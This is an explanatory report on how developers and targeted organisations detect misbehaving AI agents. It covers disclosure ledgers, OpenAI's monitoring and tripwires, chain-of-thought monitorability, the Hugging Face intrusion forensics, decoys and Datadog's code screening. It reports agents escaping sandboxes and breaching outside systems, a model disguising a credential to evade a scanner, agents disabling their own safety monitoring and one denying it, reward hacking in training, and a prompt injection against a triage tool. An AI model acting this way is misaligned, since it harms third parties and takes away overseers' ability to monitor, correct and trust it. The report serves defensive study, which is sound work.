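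The maintainer therefore seems to have been the first to notice that something was wrong with the code, while AISI was the first to understand what it was. The maintainer's refusal prevented the main harm, and it took only the habit of checking code from strangers, not a special defence against AI. But the maintainer had no way to end the run, and the agent was already looking for another way in. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

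The clearest case of a developer noticing first involved misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic said it detected the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days tracing its extent while it banned accounts and notified victims. Anthropic's monitoring of customers caught the group even though the people directing the agents had good reason to hide their purpose from the company. Some of the targets may have spotted an intruder earlier without knowing that it was using Claude.

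### The cases side by side

| Agent's operator | Target | Date of the action | Who noticed first, and how | When the target was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group using Claude (GTG-1002) | About 30 organisations | Detected mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, by monitoring its customers | During the ten-day investigation | November 2025 |
| Anthropic, in tests with Irregular | Three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by reviewing old transcripts on 23–24 July; PyPI had already removed one package | 27 July 2026; one organisation not reached by 30 July | 30 July 2026 |
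| OpenAI | RubyGems and RubyDoc.info | 5 May to 18 June 2026 | RubyGems and commercial scanners, from the flood of packages | RubyGems saw the flood itself; not told by OpenAI, as the researchers understand it | Flood: May 2026; OpenAI's role: 11 September |
| OpenAI | DSEWiki | Unclear | Apparently the Nightingale Collective | Unclear | Early September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unclear | 10 September 2026 | Unclear |
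| Meta and Google, in tests with Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI | An open-source project and several individuals | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Probably a person reviewing the code; AISI's network alert on 28 July | GitHub, which hosts the project: before 4 August | 4 August 2026 |

Who was watching at the time best explains who noticed first. Anthropic's customer monitoring was on when the company caught the espionage group, but the usual monitoring was off in the tests where Claude attacked three organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and had no system for watching its exercise live. Among the targets, RubyGems had a security team and several firms scanning its packages, while DSEWiki may have had nobody watching. The table is therefore better evidence of where monitoring was missing than of how well either side's monitoring works when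 it is on.

The rows are also not independent. Three concern OpenAI's agents within a few months of 2026, and at least two come from hacking tests, which invite this kind of behaviour. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, so the cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 need not mean that agents had started to misbehave more.

### The Manifold ledger

Manifold Security, a company that works on securing AI systems, keeps a larger collection. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the collection contained 59 incidents as of 30 October 2026, all of which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days.

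The ledger includes only publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. This excludes campaigns like GTG-1002, whose operators intended the harm, and developers may be relatively good at noticing such cases first. Other collections use different criteria. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates incidents in which a real party suffered harm from demonstrations that harm was possible, and sets aside anything it cannot verify. AISI's malicious code, which the maintainer rejected, might count fully in the ledger but not as realised harm in the registry. Comparing incident totals from different lists therefore requires checking what each one includes.

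The ledger also lacks many of the facts that would help show who noticed first. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. By Manifold's count, 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-up were not fully revealed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended standardising the contents of incident reports and requiring developers to keep further records for investigators. If companies reported when each party first saw an alert and when somebody understood it, researchers could calculate detection lags directly.

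The 70 days are not a detection lag. They are the sum of two periods:

disclosure delay = detection lag + time from recognition to publication

In Anthropic's case, nearly all the delay was detection lag. At least 85 days passed before anyone noticed the earliest incident, and publication followed six days later. AISI took at most about three days to notice and another week to publish. For some of OpenAI's incidents, the delay between detection and publication was far longer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several that OpenAI published together in September 2026. In one, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key and used it without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, more than three months before it told the public. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, and counting that delay as detection lag would wrongly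 suggest a monitoring failure.

The median is probably also too low, because some incidents that are slow to be disclosed are not in the ledger yet. An incident that began on 1 September could be in a ledger dated 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days. The later months of the ledger are therefore biased towards quick disclosures, and the median may rise as slower ones are added.

### What never becomes public

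A bigger problem is that an incident can be counted only after someone notices it, links it to an agent and publishes it. Suppose, as an illustration, that agents go out of bounds 100 times. Developers are first to notice 70 of the incidents, stop them and publish 2. Targets are first to notice 10 and publish 5. Nobody notices the remaining 20. The public record then contains 7 incidents, and targets noticed 5 of them, or 71%. A reader would conclude that targets are the better detectors, although developers caught seven times as many.

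In general, if developers notice D incidents first and publish a share p of them, and targets notice T first and publish a share q, then

targets' share of the public record = qT ÷ (qT + pD)

The public record gives only the products qT and pD, so T and D cannot be estimated without some idea of p and q.

There is reason to expect p to be low, because a developer that blocks a tool call has harmed nobody, has no victim to notify and may see an announcement as bad publicity. But q could be low too, because a target that blocks an agent as an ordinary bot has nothing to announce and often can't tell that it was an agent. The RubyGems flood was publicly known for four months as an ordinary attack, and it was recognised as an agent incident only because three researchers went back and examined the packages. Nobody knows how many other old spam campaigns would turn out to involve agents if researchers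 re-examined them.

Collections also pick up the incidents that leave public records. WitnessAI's *agentic ai security incidents* (2026), a security vendor's selection of seven, includes named companies, officially numbered software flaws and a legal ruling with damages. An agent that reads a file it should not, and does nothing with it, is unlikely to leave such a record.

One way around the problem is to review all of an operator's runs instead of starting from complaints and alerts. Anthropic's review came close to this, and AISI searched all 122 of its runs. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and neither of the two it could ask had noticed. Two is a very small sample, and both had weak defences, but they were not selected by whether they had noticed, so they are better evidence about targets than a long list of incidents that targets reported themselves.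 This method still depends on which runs the reviewers include and what they search for. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its agents had entered other people's systems without permission.

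## How developers monitor agents during training and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could both have watched their agents during the tests that went wrong in 2026, but neither had turned on its usual monitoring. OpenAI's omission is more surprising because, by March, it had already spent about five months using a model to read the work of its employees' coding agents, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The method was about nine months old when agents broke into Hugging Face.

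### Why tests are hard to watch

Developers run hacking tests to measure the most a model can do, so they can decide what protection it needs before release. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because blocked requests would have spoiled the measurement. It also left out the system prompt (standing instructions, here to stay within bounds) and the automatic review of risky commands that its products provide.

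Measuring the agent's full hacking ability required leaving out some safeguards, but not monitors. A filter that blocks hacking makes the score meaningless, and an instruction to be careful may lower it. But a monitor that silently reads the agent's work and alerts a person has no effect on what the agent can do until somebody stops the run.

Removing the standing instructions also seems to have made misbehaviour much more likely. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was less than 1% of the rate with a short generic prompt. Agents under test may therefore need closer monitoring than agents in a finished product, but OpenAI monitored them less closely.

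Impossible tasks made things worse. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some of them far more than its products allow. A developer can't always tell that a task is impossible, but it can list the tasks that no model has solved. If misbehaviour followed the same pattern as the discussion, monitoring only the unsolved 22% of tasks would catch 93% of it.

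Misbehaviour that goes undetected in training does further damage because the model learns to repeat it. Under reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that one agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for doing so, so it gave itself administrator rights over the machine. Such probing became more frequent during at least one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

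OpenAI also looked back at how often agents in training sent one another unauthorised messages. The overall rate hardly changed, so counting flags alone would not have revealed the sharp rise in more serious cases, such as passing on data.

Models often notice they are in a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what the models believe the test is measuring. That makes sense for hacking tests, where a model could easily take a warning for part of the puzzle. Claude made a similar mistake when it decided that the real internet was a simulation. Bad behaviour in a test may therefore overstate how badly the model will behave in ordinary use, but if that behaviour reaches a real company,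 the company suffers the same harm.

### Telemetry and single commands

OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from telemetry, not from monitoring the agents' reasoning. Telemetry works whatever the model writes, but during a hacking test the on-call staff could easily attribute strange traffic to the test. Agents may also gain access to the sensors, as they nearly did on 19 July when they read the sensors' credentials. OpenAI is now adding sensors to individual machines and collecting the same basic records across all its research systems. This probably takes much less computing power than having a second model read every run, but it also requires staff who can tell an odd test from an attack, and they are scarcer than computing power.

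Reviewing individual tool calls can stop an action before it happens. When OpenAI later tried Codex's reviewing model on some of the July runs, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. However, the agent has to wait for each verdict. Codex limits this delay by reviewing only the calls that need elevated permissions, so the other calls run without review.

A more basic weakness is that a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples from a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one, the model looked for other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, it disguised the credential, and said openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. In another, it was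 told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, because entrants had to post there under the rules of the public contest it was working on.

### Whole runs

In response, OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session to ask the user to look. To test it, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but in one of them an agent explored other machines and tried, without good reason, to log in to some that belonged to other employees. Those logins failed, but a monitor should detect attempts to access machines unrelated to the agent's task early.

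Reading whole runs takes more computing power than reading single calls, and it interrupts people. OpenAI made the first version of this monitoring deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to reduce needless pauses.

In its 20 July post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its investigators were connecting other agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The statement can still be true, because it covered monitored use by employees and the break-in came from unmonitored tests.

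### Reading the reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the best of these methods at revealing what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often state their intentions in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could effectively flag the cheating. The July agents were just as open, and some objected to the attack and refused to take part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A monitor can flag an action much more easily when the agent's own reasoning calls it unethical.

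The largest published trial monitored OpenAI's own coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session in full, including the reasoning, messages and tool results, and rated its severity within 30 minutes of the end. It reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months, according to AiNews. None received the highest rating. Around 1,000 received a moderate rating and went to human reviewers, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle. Many of these sessions came from staff deliberately testing the system.

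The trial also helped OpenAI fix causes of misbehaviour. One agent hit an access error, inferred that monitoring software was probably the cause, and tried several ways around it before finding a permitted solution. Its instructions had inadvertently encouraged workarounds. After OpenAI rewrote them, the behaviour became rarer but did not disappear.

It is much less clear how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, but employees tend to report the obvious ones. It also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code in secret, but OpenAI concedes that the test was unrealistically easy in many ways and that it can't yet quantify misses in ordinary use. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitoring system. Because the monitor rated sessions only after they had ended, it could not have stopped an agent partway through.

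### Cheap screening, old records and decoys

Having a large model read everything takes a lot of computing power, so in 2026 OpenAI added a stage that uses less. This stage uses activation classifiers, or probes, which are small detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity while it is producing text. Large models then follow up the probes' warnings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored agents use, though the figure varies a lot between types of work.

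OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It is still finding out whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity that they did not flag. This sample gives a rough estimate of what the probes miss:

missed cases ≈ bad cases found in the sample ÷ 0.05

If reviewers find 3 bad runs in a 5% sample of the unflagged runs, there are probably about 60 among all the unflagged runs. This estimate is less reliable when bad runs are rare. If the probes miss 10 bad runs, there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of 10) that none of them is in the sample. The estimate also leaves out bad runs that the reviewers fail to recognise.

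Retrospective review lets a developer search old runs for behaviour that it hadn't thought to look for at the time. After July, OpenAI searched millions of old runs this way and discovered that probing had increased during training. The cost depends on how closely reviewers read each run. METR and Redwood's study of the July transcripts cost around $300 a run in computing, which no large company could afford for every run.

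OpenAI is also adding tripwires to its research systems. A tripwire is a decoy credential, file or service that no legitimate user touches, so almost any use of it deserves attention. Tripwires are very useful where false alarms are the main problem, and they take few resources to run, but developers have to place them carefully. If an agent has orders to attack a machine, developers should not put decoys on that machine, because touching them would be part of the agent's job. A decoy administrator login in the shared software store would have been a better choice for OpenAI's tests. It would not have detected misbehaviour by agents that never touched it, including any that recognised it as a decoy and left it alone.

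### One alert from start to finish

Under the system that OpenAI described on 29 October, its most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to a reviewing model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that this model checks the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If an agent then started scanning a server outside its sandbox at noon, the reviewing model would check its activity by 12:30.

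The reviewer passes the case to an investigating agent, which can look up the purpose of the test and read the earlier record. In sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This could have helped on 27 June, when staff had the network alert and knew which test it came from but had no summary of what the agents were saying.

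OpenAI then has until 13:00 to meet its 30-minute target for notifying staff. If a critical security boundary seems to be involved, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams have another 30 minutes, until 13:30, to rule out a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

The last step is the most important change. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they need a good reason to let a run continue. This will stop some harmless runs, but staff can usually restart them later.

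OpenAI announced many of these measures before they were complete:

| Part of the process | August 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL training and tests that use tools | Mandatory for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better | October: every RL run and test for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, plus most work with models above GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Notice within 30 minutes of a flag | A goal | October: still moving to checks at least every 30 minutes |
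| Pause after a further 30 minutes | An instruction to staff | September: OpenAI paused training after a real alert |
| Stopping a run automatically | In development, for cases where nobody answers a page | October: possible for critical threats |
| Quick shutdown of tests across the company | In development | November: a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds |

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* is the source for the October coverage, and РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* is the source for automatic stopping. The 35-second figure is for Control Room, which OpenAI built into the machines that run its models so that each research team does not need its own off switch. On 19 July, over five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests.

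If OpenAI met all its targets, it would take at most about an hour and a half to stop an agent after the first probe. That is still much too slow to prevent a single quick act, such as the upload that exposed Hugging Face's first secrets.

OpenAI has described what it monitored earlier in two ways. On 18 August it wrote that monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of its models and on its most advanced training runs. Eight days later, it wrote in its technical report that the emphasis had been on employees' coding "rather than research workloads". The difference matters because the first message board grew out of training runs in May. If the monitors covered those runs, either they missed the message board or nobody acted on what they found. If the runs were not covered, the expansion of monitoring since August addresses the problem.

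In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend live monitoring that misses as little as possible, an alert that can pause a run automatically, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. They also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop. The guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines are better evidence of its intentions than of its practice at the time.

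Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. A pause prevents incidents while it lasts, but Anthropic will have to resume the tests eventually if it wants to know what its models can do.

### Would the new system have caught the July attack?

OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning before the breach dates from August. In October it published a more precise result from replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with the current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune reports that OpenAI believes such an alert would have let staff intervene "well before our models were able to access external services".

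That last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. Agents first reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July. An alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before the first Hugging Face secrets leaked, which would be odd to describe as "more than 30 hours". The figure fits better if OpenAI counted from 9 July, when agents broke out of the machine that held their sandbox and, that night, one of them got past the network controls. By that evening, agents had been exchanging messages for more than a day and had taken over the Modal customer's program. In that case, the alert would probably have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late for the Modal customer. OpenAI may, however, have counted from some other event.

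Any replay also has limits as evidence. OpenAI designed the new system after studying this attack, so it knew what to look for. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made them unusually easy to catch. Replaying one bad episode does not show how often the monitors would flag harmless runs in the same batch, where every agent had been told to hack something. It also does not show how staff would have reacted to an alert.

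A real case in September is better evidence. During an OpenAI training run, a model used a gap in the network settings to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Nobody had prepared the monitors for that kind of escape, and this time the staff acted. But this is only one success, and calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many escapes the monitors missed.

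### Outside evaluators

Outsiders could help find those misses. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood for a three-week test of its security systems, and they found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина. The test went further than their August work, which left out OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI has published no independent validation of the July replay, which this test did not check.

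OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. If the company published how many of these attempts its monitors detected, and how quickly, the figures would be more informative than a replay because they would cover many attacks, including some that the monitors' designers had not foreseen.

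When an outside evaluator supplies the test environment or runs the model on its own machines, the developer and the evaluator may each assume that the other is monitoring the agents. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access was a mistake of this kind. An agreement to test a model should specify who reads the agents' work during the test and who can stop the test.

### How long the reasoning will stay readable

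Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the reasoning is honest and complete enough to reveal what the model is doing. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities presented some encouraging evidence that models are bad at disguising their reasoning. They gave models instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Across more than 13 models, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. Telling them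 they were being monitored raised their control over their reasoning by at most four percentage points.

A model that cannot edit its reasoning on request might still leave out something important because training has taught it to. OpenAI's researchers saw this happen in 2025 when they penalised a model for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intentions. The researchers recommended against putting this kind of strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models.

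When a monitor catches an agent planning to cheat, the obvious response is to punish the plan, but doing so may stop the monitor from detecting such plans in future. OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to avoid this by penalising attempts to exploit the test environment while keeping the reasoning hidden from the automatic graders. This separation is easy to get wrong, and OpenAI has accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

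Newer models may already be harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI has responded by monitoring more and depending less on any single method. It wrote in September that it had introduced monitoring of complete runs for Astra, including the reasoning, and had required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. It also measures monitorability during training and before release, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

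These precautions are sensible, but they don't replace readable reasoning. A developer that could no longer read its models' reasoning would still have its logs, know what task it had assigned and be able to shut the models down, but it would lose much of its advantage over the target in judging the models' intent.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents working on internal coding tasks disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and one of them later denied it, TechCentral.ie reports. OpenAI can't yet say whether the agents were following their instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. It is making the monitoring harder to disable while it investigates, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

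## How targets detect an agent acting against them

An agent that disables its developer's monitoring still leaves traces on the systems it attacks. The target can't see the agent's task, its reasoning or what it has done elsewhere, so it has to judge the agent by its effects on those systems. But the target knows best what it permits on its own machines. In July, a monitor at OpenAI would have had to distinguish the hacking the agent was assigned from any other hacking, but Hugging Face had authorised none of it and could treat any intrusion as an attack.

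The target can also determine most reliably what damage was done. According to noze, Hugging Face used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, and confirmed that its published software still matched the expected digital fingerprints. Reading the agents' reasoning could not have settled either point, because an agent can be wrong about what it has done.

A target cannot see most of what an agent does before reaching its systems. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, 3,779 took place on 9 July, while the agents were escaping from OpenAI and setting up a way to send commands. Hugging Face could have seen little of this at the time. Detection is easier for an organisation that both runs the agent and owns the target. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026) describes a test at AISI in which a model tried to reach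 the institute's own test infrastructure through an outside service and set off a security alert.

### Rules and routines

The simplest method is a rule for a known sign of attack. For example, a program that converts datasets rarely needs to open a command line, so a rule can raise an alert whenever it does. Elastic, a security software company, matched its existing rules to the July intrusion. It recommends concentrating on four outcomes: a data-processing program starts a command line or a download, something collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, or a new program contacts an unusual address. Elastic advises customers to keep these alerts on even for an approved coding assistant. Otherwise, an intruder that took over a trusted program could do these things without raising an alert.

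A rule covers only the behaviour its author anticipated. Hugging Face's dataset loader allowed only listed web addresses, so it rejected the agents' early attempts to fetch data from an unlisted one. The agents then made the loader read files on its own machine, and the list did not cover local files. A list of suspicious addresses would have done little better, because the agents sent their commands through ordinary, reputable public services.

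The alternative is to learn what is normal and flag departures from it. If a token that staff use only from one data centre is used from a rented server, that is suspicious however the thief got it. This method can catch techniques that nobody has foreseen, but many innocent events are unusual too. Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload in many formats, so unusual activity on its machines is presumably common.

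### From weak signals to an alert

Hugging Face filters unusual events automatically rather than sending every one to a person. Much of the telemetry comes from sensors on running programs and a central store of security logs, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the company's timeline. Anomaly detection flags unusual events, a language model separates the worrying ones from everyday noise, and the system looks for connections between them.

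Some of the agents' actions show why single events were not enough. It is unclear which of them raised alerts at the time, but each would have had a plausible innocent explanation:

| What the agents did | Why one alert would have proved little |
|---|---|
| Made a dataset program read files on its own machine | Datasets come in many formats, and some loaders read local files legitimately |
| Used a machine's own credentials to request new ones | Machines renew credentials routinely |
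| Added a machine to the company's private network with a valid key | Automated systems add machines too |
| Proposed a change to internal code | Developers do this every day |

A language model can compare an alert with the surrounding records and the machine's usual job, which is hard to write into a fixed rule. Combining alerts helps more. Suppose a company checks 10,000 machines every hour, or 240,000 checks a day, for three kinds of signal, each of which appears by chance in 1% of checks, independently of the others. Alerting on one kind would produce 2,400 false alarms a day. Requiring two particular kinds on the same machine in the same hour would cut that to 24 a day, and requiring all three would cut it to about one every four days.

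This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, but a software update could set off all three on thousands of machines at once. A patient intruder could also avoid triggering them together by spreading its actions over several days or machines. The analyst has to choose a time window, and a longer one catches slower attacks but gives unrelated events more time to coincide.

A window of a few hours might have been enough to connect the agents' actions in July. According to noze, the agents took full control of a machine at 19:53 on 11 July and added it to the private network at 21:23. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential to become administrators across several groups of servers. If the first two events had both raised alerts, and the system had paged someone as soon as it connected them, staff would have had 80 minutes to prevent the third.

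The last stage of the pipeline, which sets the urgency of the combined alert, failed in July. According to ZenML, Hugging Face has since started paging staff sooner, rated some behaviours as critical on their own, and added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

An agent's noisy trial and error gives the defender more to notice, but its throwaway machines and stolen credentials make it harder to stop. Its speed makes it both easier to notice and harder to stop.

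The agent's reconstructed actions average more than 160 an hour for four and a half days, including nights. No single person could keep that up, so the pace is a warning sign. But it also gives defenders less time to respond. Hatagale reports that, with the stolen credential, the agent became administrator of two groups of servers within one second. After the first takeover, only an automatic block could have prevented the second.

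The chance of detection also rises with the number of attempts. If each of the 7,677 actions on 11 July had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of raising a serious alert, the chance of getting through the day without one would have been about 1 in 2,000. But a filter that stopped 999 out of every 1,000 harmful attempts would still let through about eight in 7,677. Against a persistent agent, detection is therefore more likely to succeed than trying to block every attempt. The attempts are not fully independent, though, because an agent that finds a trick that raises no alert can use it repeatedly.

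The agents also made mistakes that a careful human intruder probably would not. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's responders saw them repeat actions that had already succeeded, follow skilled moves with malformed commands and search for the names of test tasks. Elastic treats these mistakes as context for an investigation, not as grounds for blocking. They may be more useful for working out what kind of intruder is present. By 16 July Hugging Face had inferred that the attacker was an agent framework that seemed to be built on security-research software. This was nearly right, although it did not identify OpenAI.

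Throwaway machines make it harder to track an intruder by its address. The July agents repeatedly restarted in new environments with new names, and used more than a hundred single-use addresses to pass commands. They had footholds on eleven servers inside Hugging Face and had set up these footholds to replace themselves, so deleting them one at a time would not have worked. The defender had to cut off network access and replace credentials across the whole system.

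Valid credentials pose a different problem because the logs record a successful login, as Cardiet points out. The defender can still look for use that doesn't fit the credential. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder, apparently directed by an AI agent, used two stolen cloud credentials from 11 addresses and copied a database in under an hour. Blocking one address would have achieved little, but the use of two credentials from 11 addresses within an hour is a good reason for an alert. In the July incident at Hugging Face, the agents stole a key that let them create valid new tokens. A list of stolen tokens would not have included those, so Hugging Face would have had to notice where the requests came from or what they were for.

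### Decoys

A decoy avoids some of this ambiguity because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The security company Symantec ran one in 2026 that looked like an unprotected AI service on the internet. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from visitors looking for AI services, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed configuration files.

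One visitor's operators were looking for other people's AI models to run their attack tool at the owners' expense, and they sent the decoy the tool's entire instructions. These described about 74 tools and told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding targets, stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners. Symantec published its findings on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy did not run any of the tools. The instructions therefore show what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether it could have done it.

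A target almost never gets to read an agent's instructions. Symantec could read them only because its decoy took the place of the model, which put it in much the same position as a developer. A decoy file or login would have shown only that somebody had accessed it. The case also concerns misuse, since the operators wanted the attack. A misbehaving agent that already has a model from its developer would not need to borrow another.

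As the 127,000 requests show, a drawback of putting decoys on the public internet is that automated scanners send them a lot of traffic. A decoy login inside a private network should receive much less.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, runs a decoy server to try to detect AI agents among its visitors. The server looks vulnerable and contains hidden instructions addressed to language models. A visitor that follows them is probably a language model, and the researchers then check the timing of its responses, a method which *Hunting for AI Hackers* explains. The *LLM Agent Honeypot* has so far recorded 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and 3 confirmed ones, or about one possible agent for every 1.2 million interactions.

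This is a count of detections, not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many agents visited and ignored the hidden instructions. One visitor can also account for many interactions. The figures still show how hard it would be to find agents in public traffic by checking visitors one by one.

Speed alone would not always identify agents either. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* describes a visitor to another decoy that made 58 requests in 19 minutes, about one every 20 seconds. The researcher took it for an agent because it switched tools, picked fake credentials out of hidden comments and changed its approach partway through. This evidence is persuasive, but it comes from one session and the conclusion is inferred from behaviour.

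### Screening code at Datadog

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives about 10,000 proposed code changes a week from staff and outsiders, and a malicious one could run commands on its systems. Two language-model stages read the changes and label each one harmless or malicious, with an explanation. Malicious verdicts go to the company's security team. *When an AI agent came knocking*, sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's own post of 9 March 2026, gives a timeline of an attempt by hackerbot-claw, a self-described AI agent, to get into the company's systems.

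On 27 February, the agent proposed a change containing a hidden command at 05:26:25. An automated process ran the command 17 seconds later, and Datadog's alert came 16 seconds after that. This was very fast compared with the other cases, but the command had already run. It happened to fail, so about 18 minutes after the first proposal the agent submitted a second one that used the same weakness, and this time the command worked. Datadog merged a fix 11 hours after the first attempt.

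The alert therefore did not stop the second attempt. The harm stayed small because of rules Datadog had set for all its projects on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. The agent had gained permission to write to the project, but any change to the main version required a reviewed proposal, which automated processes could not create or approve. The agent managed only a harmless addition to a side branch.

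Datadog published neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate. At 10,000 changes a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alerts, which a security team could easily check. A rate of 1% would produce about 100, a heavier burden. The miss rate is harder to determine, and it can't be estimated from two successful detections.

Later that morning the agent posted two messages containing instructions meant to manipulate a Claude-based tool that the defenders used to sort incoming reports. Claude recognised the attempt both times and kept sorting. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is a risk for any triage system that reads text from an attacker, including lines in a security log.

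Datadog cites Anthropic's measurements of the risk. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. An attacker with 10 attempts had a 58.4% chance against the smaller Haiku 4.5. These figures come from Anthropic's own test set-up and from models it has since replaced, so they are a poor guide to current products. But they suggest that using a weaker model to save money can make a defence easier to fool. Datadog advises giving such a model only the tools it needs, keeping secrets away from it and checking its output before acting on it.

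### What vendors have measured

There are few good measurements of how often target-side defences catch agents, and security companies have an interest in making their products look ready. Elastic lists dozens of rules that fit the July attack, but does not claim complete coverage. It also replayed the intrusion through its own alert-linking product, using public reports and mock data. The product could link events that Elastic already knew belonged to one attack, which is much easier than finding them among a busy company's records.

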